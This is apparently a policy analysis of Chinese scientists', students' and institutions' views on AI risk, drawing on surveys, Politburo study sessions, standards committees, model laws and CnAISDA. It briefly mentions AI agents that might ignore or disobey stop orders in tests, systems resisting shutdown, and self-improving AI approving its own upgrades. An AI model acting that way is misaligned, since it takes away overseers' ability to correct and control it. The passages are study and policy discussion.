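Many Chinese scientists are less worried, though they attract less foreign attention. Some doubt that AI will ever reach general intelligence. *"Weak AI" is Likely to Never Become "Strong AI"*, a 2021 paper by Liu of Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, argues that systems built for particular tasks probably won't develop into general intelligence. If so, superintelligence is a distant problem and the useful question is how to get the most from narrow systems. Liu wrote before ChatGPT, and AI systems have since become far more general, so the argument looks weaker now.

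CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes Chinese scientists who think that language models are not a viable path to general AI. A scientist can hold this view and still expect general AI from some other design, which might be no easier to control.

Others accept that AI may become extremely powerful and are trying to build it. One route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* reported in June 2026 that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic on this. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes a roadmap with five levels of self-improving AI, which 35 Chinese researchers published in September. They came from leading universities and technology companies, according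 to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026), and called their report *The Last AI Built by Humans*. Gao and Huang had warned of the dangers of recursive self-improvement only five years earlier.

Some AI developers see risks in what they are building. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, regards self-improvement as a critical route to general AI but also thinks it creates new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). Two of Zhou's students led a project on AI that improves AI, which the technology outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) covered in *谷歌Jeff Dean离职创业押注AI自动研究* (2026). Zhou's 45-degree rule permits such work as long as safety keeps pace. But this means a scientist's stated concern is a poor predictor of what their students and laboratory will build.

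Some researchers fall between the sceptics and the builders and worry mostly about what people will do with AI. They rarely make public statements about this worry, so surveys are the best way to find them.

### What surveys show

The newest relevant survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), is global. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. It asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the free-text answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3.4% of answers concerned existential risk. Another 4.0% concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human values and instructions, so the 3.4% figure somewhat understates the fear of losing control. On a separate question,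 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

Roughly 300 respondents, about 8% of those who named a country, worked in China. O'Donovan and colleagues published no separate results for them and ran the survey only in English, so the 3% figure for researchers who put existential risk first cannot be applied to Chinese researchers specifically. The finding does show that AI researchers in general, including those in China who publish in English, are a very different group from the people who sign open letters.

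The main Chinese survey is older and seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 valid responses collected between May and July 2021. It defines "strong AI" as AI at or above human level in every respect, and one of its questions was "Do you think Strong AI poses existential risks to human?"

| Answer | All respondents | Scholars with academic honours |
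|---|---|---|
| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68% | 72% |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77% | 79% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 69% | 69% |

If everyone answered both of the first two questions, at least 45% of respondents thought that strong AI posed an existential risk and should be developed anyway. These views may be compatible, since someone who puts the risk at 1% can answer yes to a yes-or-no question about whether it exists, just like someone who puts it at 50%. Many respondents also thought that strong AI was decades away, which leaves time to make it safe.

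The sample has problems. Zeng and Sun distributed the questionnaire through the messaging app WeChat and groups of friends, and only about 29% of respondents worked in AI. The AI workers were less convinced of the existential risk than respondents from other fields. The sample included only 63 honoured scholars. Two of the eight prominent voices were also involved in the survey. Zeng was already interested in the dangers of AI, and Huang helped recruit participants.

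The 68% and 3% results are easier to reconcile than they appear. A researcher who thinks superintelligence might destroy humanity in 2070 and deepfakes will be used to swindle people this year could truthfully answer yes to Zeng and Sun and name deepfakes in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. The second answer may matter more for policy, because ministers mostly ask experts what to deal with first. Both surveys predate the AI agents that Fang cited in November 2026. Nobody appears to have published a newer survey of Chinese AI researchers, although Corvino and Li (2024) questioned more than a thousand students in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*

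### Can we trust what scientists say in public?

Scientists who depend on the state have reason to follow its position, but for years the leadership had not settled on one about AI risk, which gave them more freedom to speak. Even then, some pessimists may have kept quiet, since censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers and the public are highly optimistic, but a reporter cannot easily tell whether pessimists are absent or just silent. Early warnings, such as Fang's in 2020 and Huang's in 2021, are better evidence of sincere belief than anything said after Xi's 2026 speech.

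*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that many of these warnings come from speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences, with no promotion in English. That is a good reason to doubt the common suspicion abroad that the warnings are meant for foreign audiences. The essay also acknowledges that some experts may talk about safety partly to join a global class of farsighted technologists.

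Zeng's 2026 interview first appeared in Chinese in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper (人民日报, 2026), so the Chinese and English versions can be compared directly. The central warning, including the preference for going slower, is the same in both, but the blame differs slightly. In the Chinese version, the interviewer complains that some developed countries have floored the accelerator, and Zeng assigns special responsibility to "developed countries" with advanced technology. The English version refers to "countries with advanced AI technologies". China calls itself a developing country, so a Chinese reader would probably take the Chinese wording to mean the United States, while a foreign reader of the English wording would naturally include China.

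### Do they share a belief?

Haas required members of an epistemic community to share causal beliefs, and the eight scientists meet that standard only loosely. All of them think AI could become too capable for humans to control, but they disagree about why. A scientist who expects the loss of control to begin with machine consciousness will watch for different warning signs from one who, like Fang, expects it to begin with a badly designed reward.

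They also lack an agreed definition of the "loss of control" they fear. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) finds no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. Writers generally treat the term as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on how much control they think people should have. This makes it hard to agree on what would prove that control had been lost. If an agent ignores one order in a thousand in a laboratory test, one researcher could call it loss of control and another an ordinary software fault.

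Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue come closest to meeting Haas's condition. Their 2023 paper sets out a shared account of how people could lose control of AI and what governments should do about it. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have since signed joint statements with foreign scientists and the call for a ban. But Western researchers helped write these texts, which makes Chinese scientists' influence harder to trace. If a Chinese regulator adopted the paper's proposals, the idea could have come from researchers at Tsinghua, in Montreal or both. Fang's prohibitions would be easier to trace. If China let AI systems improve themselves but forbade them to approve their own upgrades, the rule could be traced fairly clearly to him, unless officials were already drafting it before he spoke.

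## What do students at elite universities believe, and does it matter?

Most of the senior scientists who warn about AI are over fifty, and their successors are probably now studying at Tsinghua or Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. In April 2024, most students there did not share the scientists' fears. If they did, concern about AI might spread through the state as their careers advanced.

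### The 2024 survey

Corvino and Li questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University between 18 and 20 April 2024. (Their methods note reverses the two numbers.) They recruited through Treehole (树洞), an online platform at each university that only current students can use. Each respondent received a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80) through WeChat. The researchers limited each account to one response and used IP addresses to screen out people from elsewhere. They took most of their questions from American polls so they could compare the answers.

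These precautions kept out bots and outsiders, but the sample was not random. Students who answer questions about AI for a small payment may differ from their classmates.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral or unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 26% | 14% | 61% |
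| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% | 21% | 43% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 18% | 33% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 19% | 64% |

(The article's opening summary misprints two of these figures, giving 31% for regulation and 7% for cooperation.)

The 85% support for regulation is the most striking result, but hard to interpret without knowing how many students would want the government to regulate almost anything. China had been regulating AI since 2021, so the students may simply have been approving of the status quo. Agreeing was also the politically safe answer, and respondents had given their WeChat IDs to be paid. But American polls that Corvino and Li cite found 70% and 82% support for regulation without any such pressure.

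The answers on cooperation are ambiguous too. A student might disagree with the statement because they think China and the United States must work together, or because they think AI will turn out badly whatever the two countries do. The result also doesn't show that students would accept limits on Chinese AI in return for American ones. CISS's *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security*, a national survey from a Tsinghua research centre, found that respondents supported economic cooperation with the United States while believing that it was trying to contain China.

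Students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. But when Corvino and Li asked students which risk from AI concerned them most, existential risk was the second most common first choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy (27%). The two rankings are compatible, because a student may think nuclear war is much likelier to end humanity and still regard extinction as one of the worst things AI could cause.

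Support for a pause was about twice as common as the belief that AI could threaten humanity, so at least half of those who wanted a pause must have had some other reason or been unsure about the threat. Answers also depend heavily on the wording. People readily support safety rules in general, but fewer agree when the question mentions stopping something. Corvino and Li cite an earlier Chinese survey from Zeng Yi's Center for Long-Term AI, in which 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and another 6% supported a pause on all research into large models. In the same survey, 91% wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework for large models used in social services.

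Among men, 83% expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 76% of women. Tsinghua students were less likely than Peking University students to think that AI would overtake human intelligence, although Tsinghua focuses more on science and its students reported knowing more about AI. Familiarity with AI evidently did not make students expect superintelligence. Those who knew the systems of early 2024 well may also have been more aware of their failures.

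The students were less worried than Americans about extinction, but no less worried about AI's effects on their own lives. Among the students, 31% worried about these effects and 49% did not, whereas 72% of American adults told Rethink Priorities that they worried little or not at all.

All this predates DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that impressed people worldwide in January 2025, and the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek may have made students prouder and the agents may have made them more fearful, so it is unclear which way their views have moved.

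### What newer surveys ask

Newer surveys of Chinese students mostly cover how they use AI for their studies. 刘, 程 and colleagues (2026), in *超九成受访大学生将AI作为“全能学伴”* ("Over 90% of surveyed students use AI as an all-round study companion"), report 1,032 responses to a questionnaire from the newspaper *China Youth Daily*. About 99% of the students had used AI in their studies, and 47% used it almost every day. Their most common complaints were wrong or outdated answers (57%) and a decline in their own ability to think and write (48%). 83% wanted their universities to set rules for AI study tools, which suggests that students support regulating everyday uses of AI as well as dangerous ones.

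Wang, Wang and Lin (2025) reported in *Over 70% of Chinese University Students Call for AI Improvements* that 97% of 1,461 students had encountered AI "hallucinations", or convincing falsehoods. In *Perceptions of AI in Higher Education*, Yan, Wu and colleagues surveyed students at a top-tier Chinese university, but about AI in teaching. Nobody appears to have repeated the extinction questions at Tsinghua or Peking University since 2024.

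Surveys of the general public suggest that optimism has lasted. According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, more than 85% of Chinese respondents in Stanford's 2026 AI Index saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) reports 69% from another survey. Asterisk warns that in a country that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same from outside. Someone who learns to use AI because they fear being left behind may well tell a pollster that it is beneficial.

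People in China mostly have ordinary worries about AI. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, cites a Chinese survey of over 7,000 people in which the top risk, chosen by 46%, was that overuse of AI would weaken people's abilities. Concern about losing jobs to AI had fallen from 61% to 39%.

### The slow route, through government

Some students at elite universities will run the country. Many enter government through the selected-graduate scheme (选调生, *xuandiaosheng*), in which provincial Party organisation departments recruit promising graduates and usually send them to a village or township for about two years before moving them up. Central bodies also recruit some graduates directly. Each elite university probably supplies a few hundred selected graduates a year, out of a graduating class of roughly 10,000.

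These recruits are unlikely to think exactly like the students on Treehole. The scheme favours Party members and student leaders, and candidates must pass political vetting. Most will also spend their careers on matters such as farming, housing and local budgets.

The Party's rules on promotion, revised in 2019, set a minimum timetable. An official normally needs five years of work before taking a leadership post in a division, the basic working unit of a ministry. After that, a deputy must serve two years before becoming a chief, and a chief must serve three before becoming a deputy at the next level up. Someone promoted as early as the rules allow would become a deputy division head after 5 years, a bureau director after 12 and a vice-minister after 15. Hardly anyone rises that fast. Vice-ministers are mostly in their fifties, so someone who leaves university at 25 would typically need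 about 30 years to reach that rank. The table gives rough estimates for the class of 2024.

| Position | Years after graduation | When the class of 2024 gets there | Likely power over AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant or junior engineer | 0–3 | 2024–27 | Drafts tests, summaries and technical clauses |
| Division head | 10–15 | 2034–39 | Manages the drafting of a rule |
| Bureau director | 20–25 | 2044–49 | Proposes rules and bargains with other ministries |
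| Vice-minister | 27–32 | 2051–56 | Approves rules and advises top leaders |
| Politburo member | 35–40 | 2059–64 | Helps set national priorities |

An academic can skip the junior ranks of government and still take almost as long to reach high office as an official who rose through them. Chen Jining earned his first degree at Tsinghua in 1986, then became an environmental scientist and later the university's president. He entered government 29 years after that degree, as environment minister in 2015, and joined the Politburo seven years later.

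Few graduates reach senior government posts. Suppose the two universities together send 600 selected graduates into government each year, and 17% of them, or about 100, think AI could threaten humanity. If one in 50 of those reached vice-ministerial rank, which is probably generous, each year's class would produce two worried vice-ministers in the 2050s, and possibly neither would work on AI.

### Would their views survive?

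The best-known evidence that student opinions last comes from Bennington College in the United States. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb found that women who became more liberal there in the 1930s had mostly stayed liberal some 25 years later, particularly if their husbands and friends held similar views. Young Chinese officials face almost the opposite conditions, because the colleagues and superiors on whom their promotion depends will expect them to agree with the current Party line.

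The careers of successful officials make early beliefs look more durable than they are. Wang Huning, for example, argued as a young academic in the 1980s that China needed strong central leadership to modernise, and he had not obviously changed his mind by the time he joined the Politburo Standing Committee in 2017. But his view suited the leaders he served, and someone equally talented who had argued for dividing power would probably not have risen.

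Another problem is that events may settle beliefs about AI, unlike beliefs about politics. A student who doubted in 2024 that AI would ever be more intelligent than humans will probably know the answer long before becoming a vice-minister. General attitudes, such as trust in technology or in state regulation, are more likely to last, but they could support almost any AI policy.

### The fast route, through laboratories and standards

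A new graduate can affect technical work almost at once. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework had reached version 3.0 by September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. A student who answered the survey and graduated the same summer could have worked on that version only two years later.

Small technical choices can matter a lot. For example, a 26-year-old engineer might draft a test of whether an AI agent obeys an order to stop. If the agent disobeys 1% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that it won't disobey at all in 50 trials, but 1,000 trials will almost certainly reveal the fault. A minister is unlikely ever to hear about this choice, and an engineer who takes loss of control seriously is more likely to ask for the extra trials.

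Senior people still decide what goes forward. TC260 recently set up a working group on AI safety. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs it, and its vice-chairs come from four state-linked technical bodies, including a research institute of the police ministry, according to AI Safety in China. The committee has also published a report on the safety of AI agents, which at 90 pages is long enough to give junior staff plenty of work. Other reports come from small teams. The translation newsletter ChinAI notes that a 2025 governance report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, had four authors, drawn from the academy, an industry alliance and two ministries.

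The fast route could spread complacency as easily as concern. In a report summarised by AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly general AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Most of the students surveyed in 2024 would probably have agreed, so there is no reason to think the ranking would have been higher if more of them had joined the drafting team.

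Work inside companies is harder to judge. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes Chinese laboratories as defining general AI by whether it is "smart enough to do human work", and a recruit who absorbs that definition may come to see safety as a matter of reliable products. ByteDance has opened a new safety department, which should give worried graduates somewhere to work. But China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only nine of the 31 had results published at or before launch. Companies may test more in private, but a young researcher whose results stay inside the company influences the company at most.

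People can also take what they learn from one institution to another. Zhang Chi, whom Che interviewed for *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, worked at ByteDance from 2025 to 2026 and then became an assistant professor at Peking University. A professor with recent experience at a leading lab can teach students and may be asked for advice decades before a classmate in the civil service becomes a vice-minister.

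### Training more advisers

Corvino and Li's averages are less informative about research careers, because a small minority of students could supply all the advisers the state needs. Tsinghua and Peking University together have roughly 100,000 students. If only 5% of them thought that AI could threaten humanity, that would still be 5,000 people, and a few dozen capable specialists would noticeably enlarge China's AI safety community.

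Chinese research on frontier AI safety is growing. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Monthly counts can vary, and more papers do not necessarily mean more policy advisers, but research groups train students as they publish. Most of the groups are at universities, and it is unclear how much funding reaches independent researchers.

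Junior researchers also bring foreign ideas into Chinese debates by writing digests, which they can do without holding any rank. When an international panel led by Yoshua Bengio published its second AI safety report in February 2026, two research assistants at a Fudan University governance centre summarised it for Chinese readers in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026). AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* suggests that such digests can feed into the rule-making process that Sheehan described.

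Safety fellowships, which pay newcomers to do research under a mentor, could speed this up. One, MATS, has supported a researcher working on China's AI governance. But someone can know about Chinese policy without being able to advise on it, and a foreign fellowship may count against a candidate in political vetting. A doctoral student in Beijing whose supervisor already advises a ministry has a better chance. The student might draft part of a confidential report within two years, though officials would read it because of the supervisor's name.

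## Through which channels do scientists reach Chinese policymakers?

Scientists can reach Chinese policymakers by writing confidential reports, lecturing the Politburo, sitting on a ministry's committee, drafting technical standards or publishing model laws. Each channel has its own gatekeeper, and nearly all the gatekeepers work for the Party or the state. A confidential report by a Beijing doctoral student and a well-connected supervisor would also compete with thousands of others for a leader's attention.

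### Confidential reports

Chinese leaders get much of their information from internal reports (内参, *neican*), restricted-circulation documents written for officials. The news agency Xinhua, the academies, think tanks and large universities produce them. A scientist typically writes two or three pages on one problem and adds a few recommendations. The scientist's institution decides whether to submit the report, and staff in the Party's or the government's general office choose which reports leaders see.

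A leader who wants action on a report writes an instruction (批示, *pishi*) on it. Wen-Hsuan Tsai, a political scientist in Taiwan, described the system in *A Unique Pattern of Policymaking in China's Authoritarian Regime* (2015). Leaders who only circle their names show that they have read the report but ask for nothing. If they tell a particular minister to study the matter and propose measures, the ministry has to act and report back. The best-known success is a 1986 letter from four scientists to Deng Xiaoping, which led to a national technology programme.

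Many universities count a written instruction towards promotion, much like an article in a leading journal. Academics therefore have good reason to write about whatever already interests the leadership, and an unsolicited warning is a riskier use of their time.

No internal report on loss of control seems to have become public together with a leader's instruction. The nearest example is a letter from Andrew Yao to Xi. Xi publicly replied in June 2024 and praised Yao's scientific work, so Yao can evidently reach him. Three weeks later, Yao told a Shanghai conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Nobody outside the system knows whether Yao has ever put that warning in a letter to Xi.

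### Academy studies

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering also formally advise the state. Academicians propose a study, or a government body commissions one, and a team works on it for a year or more. The academy's leadership then approves the report and submits it. Usually only academicians can lead such a study. Existing academicians elect new ones, although the Party vets candidates.

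This channel produced perhaps the best-documented case of scientists shaping Chinese AI policy. In 2015 the engineering academy began a large study of "AI 2.0" under Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former vice-president of the academy. In an article the next year, Pan set out five research directions: big-data intelligence, crowd intelligence, cross-media intelligence, human-machine hybrid intelligence and autonomous systems. The State Council's national AI plan of July 2017 contains the same five. Officials working only from foreign reports would be unlikely to produce the same list.

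But Pan's group and the leadership both wanted China to build AI faster. The plan included a timetable for developing AI regulation, but its main purpose was growth. The case shows that academicians can write the content of a national plan when they and the leaders want the same thing, though advice to slow down would be a much harder test of their influence.

### Lectures to the Politburo

Politburo study sessions are one of the most direct ways for scientists to reach China's top leaders. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, describes these as regular two-hour meetings on a subject that the General Secretary considers a priority. An academic or government expert lectures, the members discuss the subject, and Xi gives closing remarks. Lecturers at past sessions have described months of preparation, in which officials reviewed their text and made them rehearse. Scientists who are invited to lecture therefore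 have very little freedom to say anything unexpected.

The Politburo has held two sessions on AI, according to *Forum: Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* from DigiChina, a Stanford University project. Gao Wen lectured at the first, in October 2018, where Xi called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". Nobody has published what Gao told the Politburo, so it is unclear whether Xi's phrase came from him. Gao later co-wrote the 2021 paper on catastrophic self-improvement, but it came more than two years after the lecture and doesn't show what he said there.

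Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the second session, on 25 April 2025. Zheng is better known for work on machine vision and self-driving cars than for warnings about AI. According to the official account, translated by CSET (2025), Zheng also "put forth suggestions for work", but the account doesn't list them. Xi's call that day for monitoring, early warning and emergency response could have come from Zheng, from officials who drafted the remarks beforehand, or from both.

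The choice of topic for a session is more informative than the lecture. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that the sessions can signal which issues senior leaders consider important. The leadership has already put the subject on its agenda before a scientist speaks.

### Committees and drafting groups

Ministries appoint expert committees to advise them on particular fields, as the government has done on climate change. The science ministry set up its AI governance committee in 2019, with Xue Lan as chair and Zeng Yi among the members. The committee drafts texts, which the ministry publishes. The eight principles it drafted in 2019 included privacy, controllability and "agile governance". These principles and the committee's 2021 norms on human control are not binding. The ministry picks the committee's members, and it lost influence over AI rules after 2023, which made the committee less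 useful to those members.

The national science and technology ethics committee is better connected. The leadership approved plans for it in 2019, after the scientist He Jiankui caused a scandal by editing the genes of embryos that became babies. Since 2023 it has worked under the Party's science and technology commission. That year, ministries also issued rules requiring outside experts to review the ethics of some research projects, including those involving highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger people's safety or health. Unlike a statement of principles, such a review can delay a project. Ethics experts have therefore gained a role in enforcement, although the rules grew out of worries about biology and medicine as much as AI.

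The drafting groups of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) matter more for binding rules than any standing committee. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that the CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation. Most only comment, but some write parts of the text, occasionally as members of a formal "expert drafting small group".

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) sends a draft regulation first to its other bureaus and then to other ministries. It then publishes the draft for comment, revises it and sends it to the ministries again. Who gets consulted depends partly on which bureau is in charge, because each bureau head has a network of trusted experts. The law bureau appears to have drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms, and the cybersecurity bureau appears to have drafted those on generative AI. An AI scientist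 whose only CAC contacts are in the law bureau might never hear about a draft on AI testing.

The CAC also uses the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) runs in practice. In 2019 the CAC asked the alliance to form a committee on AI and online content. The committee held technical workshops with companies and academics, collected examples of deepfakes and drafted requirements for recommendation systems. Sheehan treats this work as a preview of the later regulations. The alliance founded a committee on safety and security in September 2023 under the same CAICT director, Shi Lin. The alliance remains well connected. A former vice-minister of industry chairs its strategy committee, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). But AI companies are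 important members, so a scientist has to make the case for caution to companies that would bear the cost.

### Proposals from deputies

Each March the National People's Congress meets in Beijing alongside the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body. Together they have about 5,000 members, including scientists and the founders of technology companies, and the Communist Party controls who gets a seat. Thirty Congress deputies can together introduce a bill, and any deputy can make a suggestion. Conference members submit proposals. Staff pass each suggestion or proposal to the responsible ministry, which must reply, normally within three months.

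The ministry can meet the requirement to reply by writing that it is already working on the problem. In March 2025 Lei Jun, founder of the electronics company Xiaomi and a deputy, called for tougher action against AI face-swapping and voice imitation. The CAC and other agencies issued rules on labelling AI-generated content that same month. They had published the draft six months earlier, so Lei was supporting a policy that was nearly finished.

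Scientists can also speak collectively through official associations. *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) reports that 16 scientific and technological associations issued a joint initiative in April 2026, which the China Association for Science and Technology announced. The associations asked for people-centred AI governance that guards against risks. This was already government policy, so few officials would have had to change anything to agree.

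### Writing the standards

TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, gives scientists a steadier channel to policymakers. It dates from 2002, and its secretariat sits in an institute of the industry ministry. An organisation proposes a standard and, if the committee approves the project, leads the group that drafts it. The committee then invites public comment, members vote, and the national standards authorities issue the final version. Only organisations can be members, so a scientist normally needs to work for one to take part.

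This can take years, but the committee can issue a technical document more quickly. It did so with its security requirements for generative AI in February 2024, and regulators could use them well before they became a national standard in April 2025. In December 2024, the committee also published a draft guide to handling emergencies involving generative AI, which it completed in September 2025. Zhang and colleagues call the guide China's first attempt at a structured emergency response plan for the technology.

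As chair of the committee's working group on AI safety, Zhou Bowen can influence which tests become standards. Large technology companies also supply drafters. These companies know best what a test would cost, and they will prefer tests that their own models can pass. Scientists can still win arguments about thresholds in the working group, even if no minister takes an interest.

Chinese standards usually list the organisations and people who drafted them. A researcher can match those names to the drafters' earlier papers and compare a standard's first draft with its final text. Neither is possible for an internal report.

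### Scholars' draft laws

Legal scholars in China sometimes write an entire bill before the government does, as they did before the Property Law of 2007. They publish the draft, discuss it at seminars with officials and hope the eventual drafters will borrow from it. Although anyone can write such a draft, officials decide which ones to read.

Two groups have drafted AI laws. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first version of its Model AI Law in 2023. It proposed a "negative list" of AI activities that would require a permit, and a national AI office to stop ministries from issuing overlapping rules. It would also require human control and make developers of foundation models report on their social responsibilities (Webster and colleagues, *Forum*, 2023). A second group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, circulated a rival draft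 in 2024. That draft would generally let developers train models on copyrighted material (Zhang and Yang, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, English translation). Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) contrast the Model Law's centralised, precautionary approach with the rival draft's more flexible tiers.

The permit list would matter a lot to a scientist worried about self-improving AI, because the state could add that research to it. Neither draft has become law, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) confirms that China had still not enacted a general AI law by October 2026. Since the State Council's 2023 announcement, official plans have switched to a vaguer call for legislation on AI's "healthy development". Many observers took this to mean that the government had paused work on a single law, according to *AI Governance in Higher Education*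 (2025). Although the drafts are easy to trace, they may never lead to a law.

### State laboratories

State-backed laboratories can influence policy by producing the evidence and tests that officials lack. Their researchers test models or develop methods, and a ministry or standards committee may then adopt those methods. Officials control this channel by setting the laboratories' budgets and appointing their directors.

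The Beijing Academy of AI has mainly brought people together. Its annual conference has included a forum on AI safety with Chinese and foreign speakers, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more testing. In July 2025 it published, with Concordia AI, a framework for managing frontier AI risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models.

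AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Borrowing proven tools is sensible, but it makes the laboratory's influence harder to trace. If a Chinese standard requires a deception test like the Shanghai laboratory's, that test may have come from Britain. By July 2026 the laboratory was also promoting a "Safety Capability Maturity Model" for grading organisations. If TC260 adopted that model, the laboratory's influence would be much easier to recognise.

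### CnAISDA

In February 2025 several of these institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The idea goes back to November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park, and some Chinese experts wanted one too. At the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in an exchange with Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk.

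For months several groups seemed to compete for the role. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and Singer and colleagues found websites that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In November 2024, the United States convened the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, whose ten initial members did not include China. CnAISDA debuted in Paris three months later, alongside the next major AI summit.

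It has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of AI
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

CCID, which belongs to the industry ministry, has done little work on AI safety and may be in CnAISDA to handle administration or represent industry. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that the member list leaves out the new safety institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. Zeng Yi directs the Beijing institute but takes part in CnAISDA through the Institute of Automation. By choosing a network, the government avoided having to pick one institution over the others.

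ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* describes safety institutes as government-backed technical bodies that focus on advanced AI. CnAISDA only partly fits that description. Its hosts in Paris said it had the government's support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) has since confirmed this. But in autumn 2025 it still had no dedicated staff or budget of its own. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff, who test models from leading companies.

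CnAISDA has no known power to demand access to a model, order a test or delay a release. The British institute can't block a release either and relies on companies' cooperation, so the two differ more in capacity than in legal authority. CnAISDA's members test models, but they were already doing so before it was founded.

The association's main job is to talk to foreigners, but in July 2025 it also hosted a renewal of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had first made through the industry alliance. DeepSeek was missing from the second round. A year later, the association held a closed evening meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants, where Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026), a report on the meeting by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance,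 still describes the association as a "collaborative network" and does not mention new staff or powers.

CnAISDA might nonetheless influence leaders at home. Its founding document, released in February 2025, calls for early warning about AI systems that could cause catastrophe or threaten human survival. Ten weeks later Xi spoke of early warning at the Politburo session, and Singer and colleagues suggest that the group may be affecting the leadership's thinking. The shared wording is weak evidence of this, because Chinese officials also talk about monitoring, early warning and emergency response for floods and epidemics. The English version of the founding document calls for early warning "thresholds", which would commit someone to choosing a number, while the Chinese version calls only for warnings.

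### How much does advice count?

Sheehan has done the most detailed research on these channels for AI policy. He starts with a finished regulation and traces its unusual terms and requirements back through state media, academic work and interviews. For instance, he traced "deep synthesis" to Tencent because the term had never appeared in Chinese state media before the company's research institute used it in a May 2020 report.

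The clause protecting delivery riders is even better evidence, because advisers who helped with the regulation told Sheehan where it came from. Chinese sociologists had spent years surveying riders. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used their research in a long article about algorithms that pushed riders to run red lights. The article caused an enormous public outcry, which the advisers named as the reason for the clause. Delivery companies then changed their software. Meituan said its algorithm now produced four estimates of the delivery time and used the longest.

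Sheehan's method starts with provisions that made it into a regulation, so it can't show how many good proposals were dropped along the way. Advisers may also exaggerate their own importance. The sociologists seem to have succeeded largely because of the outcry, but there is no comparable public anger about AI systems that might resist shutdown.

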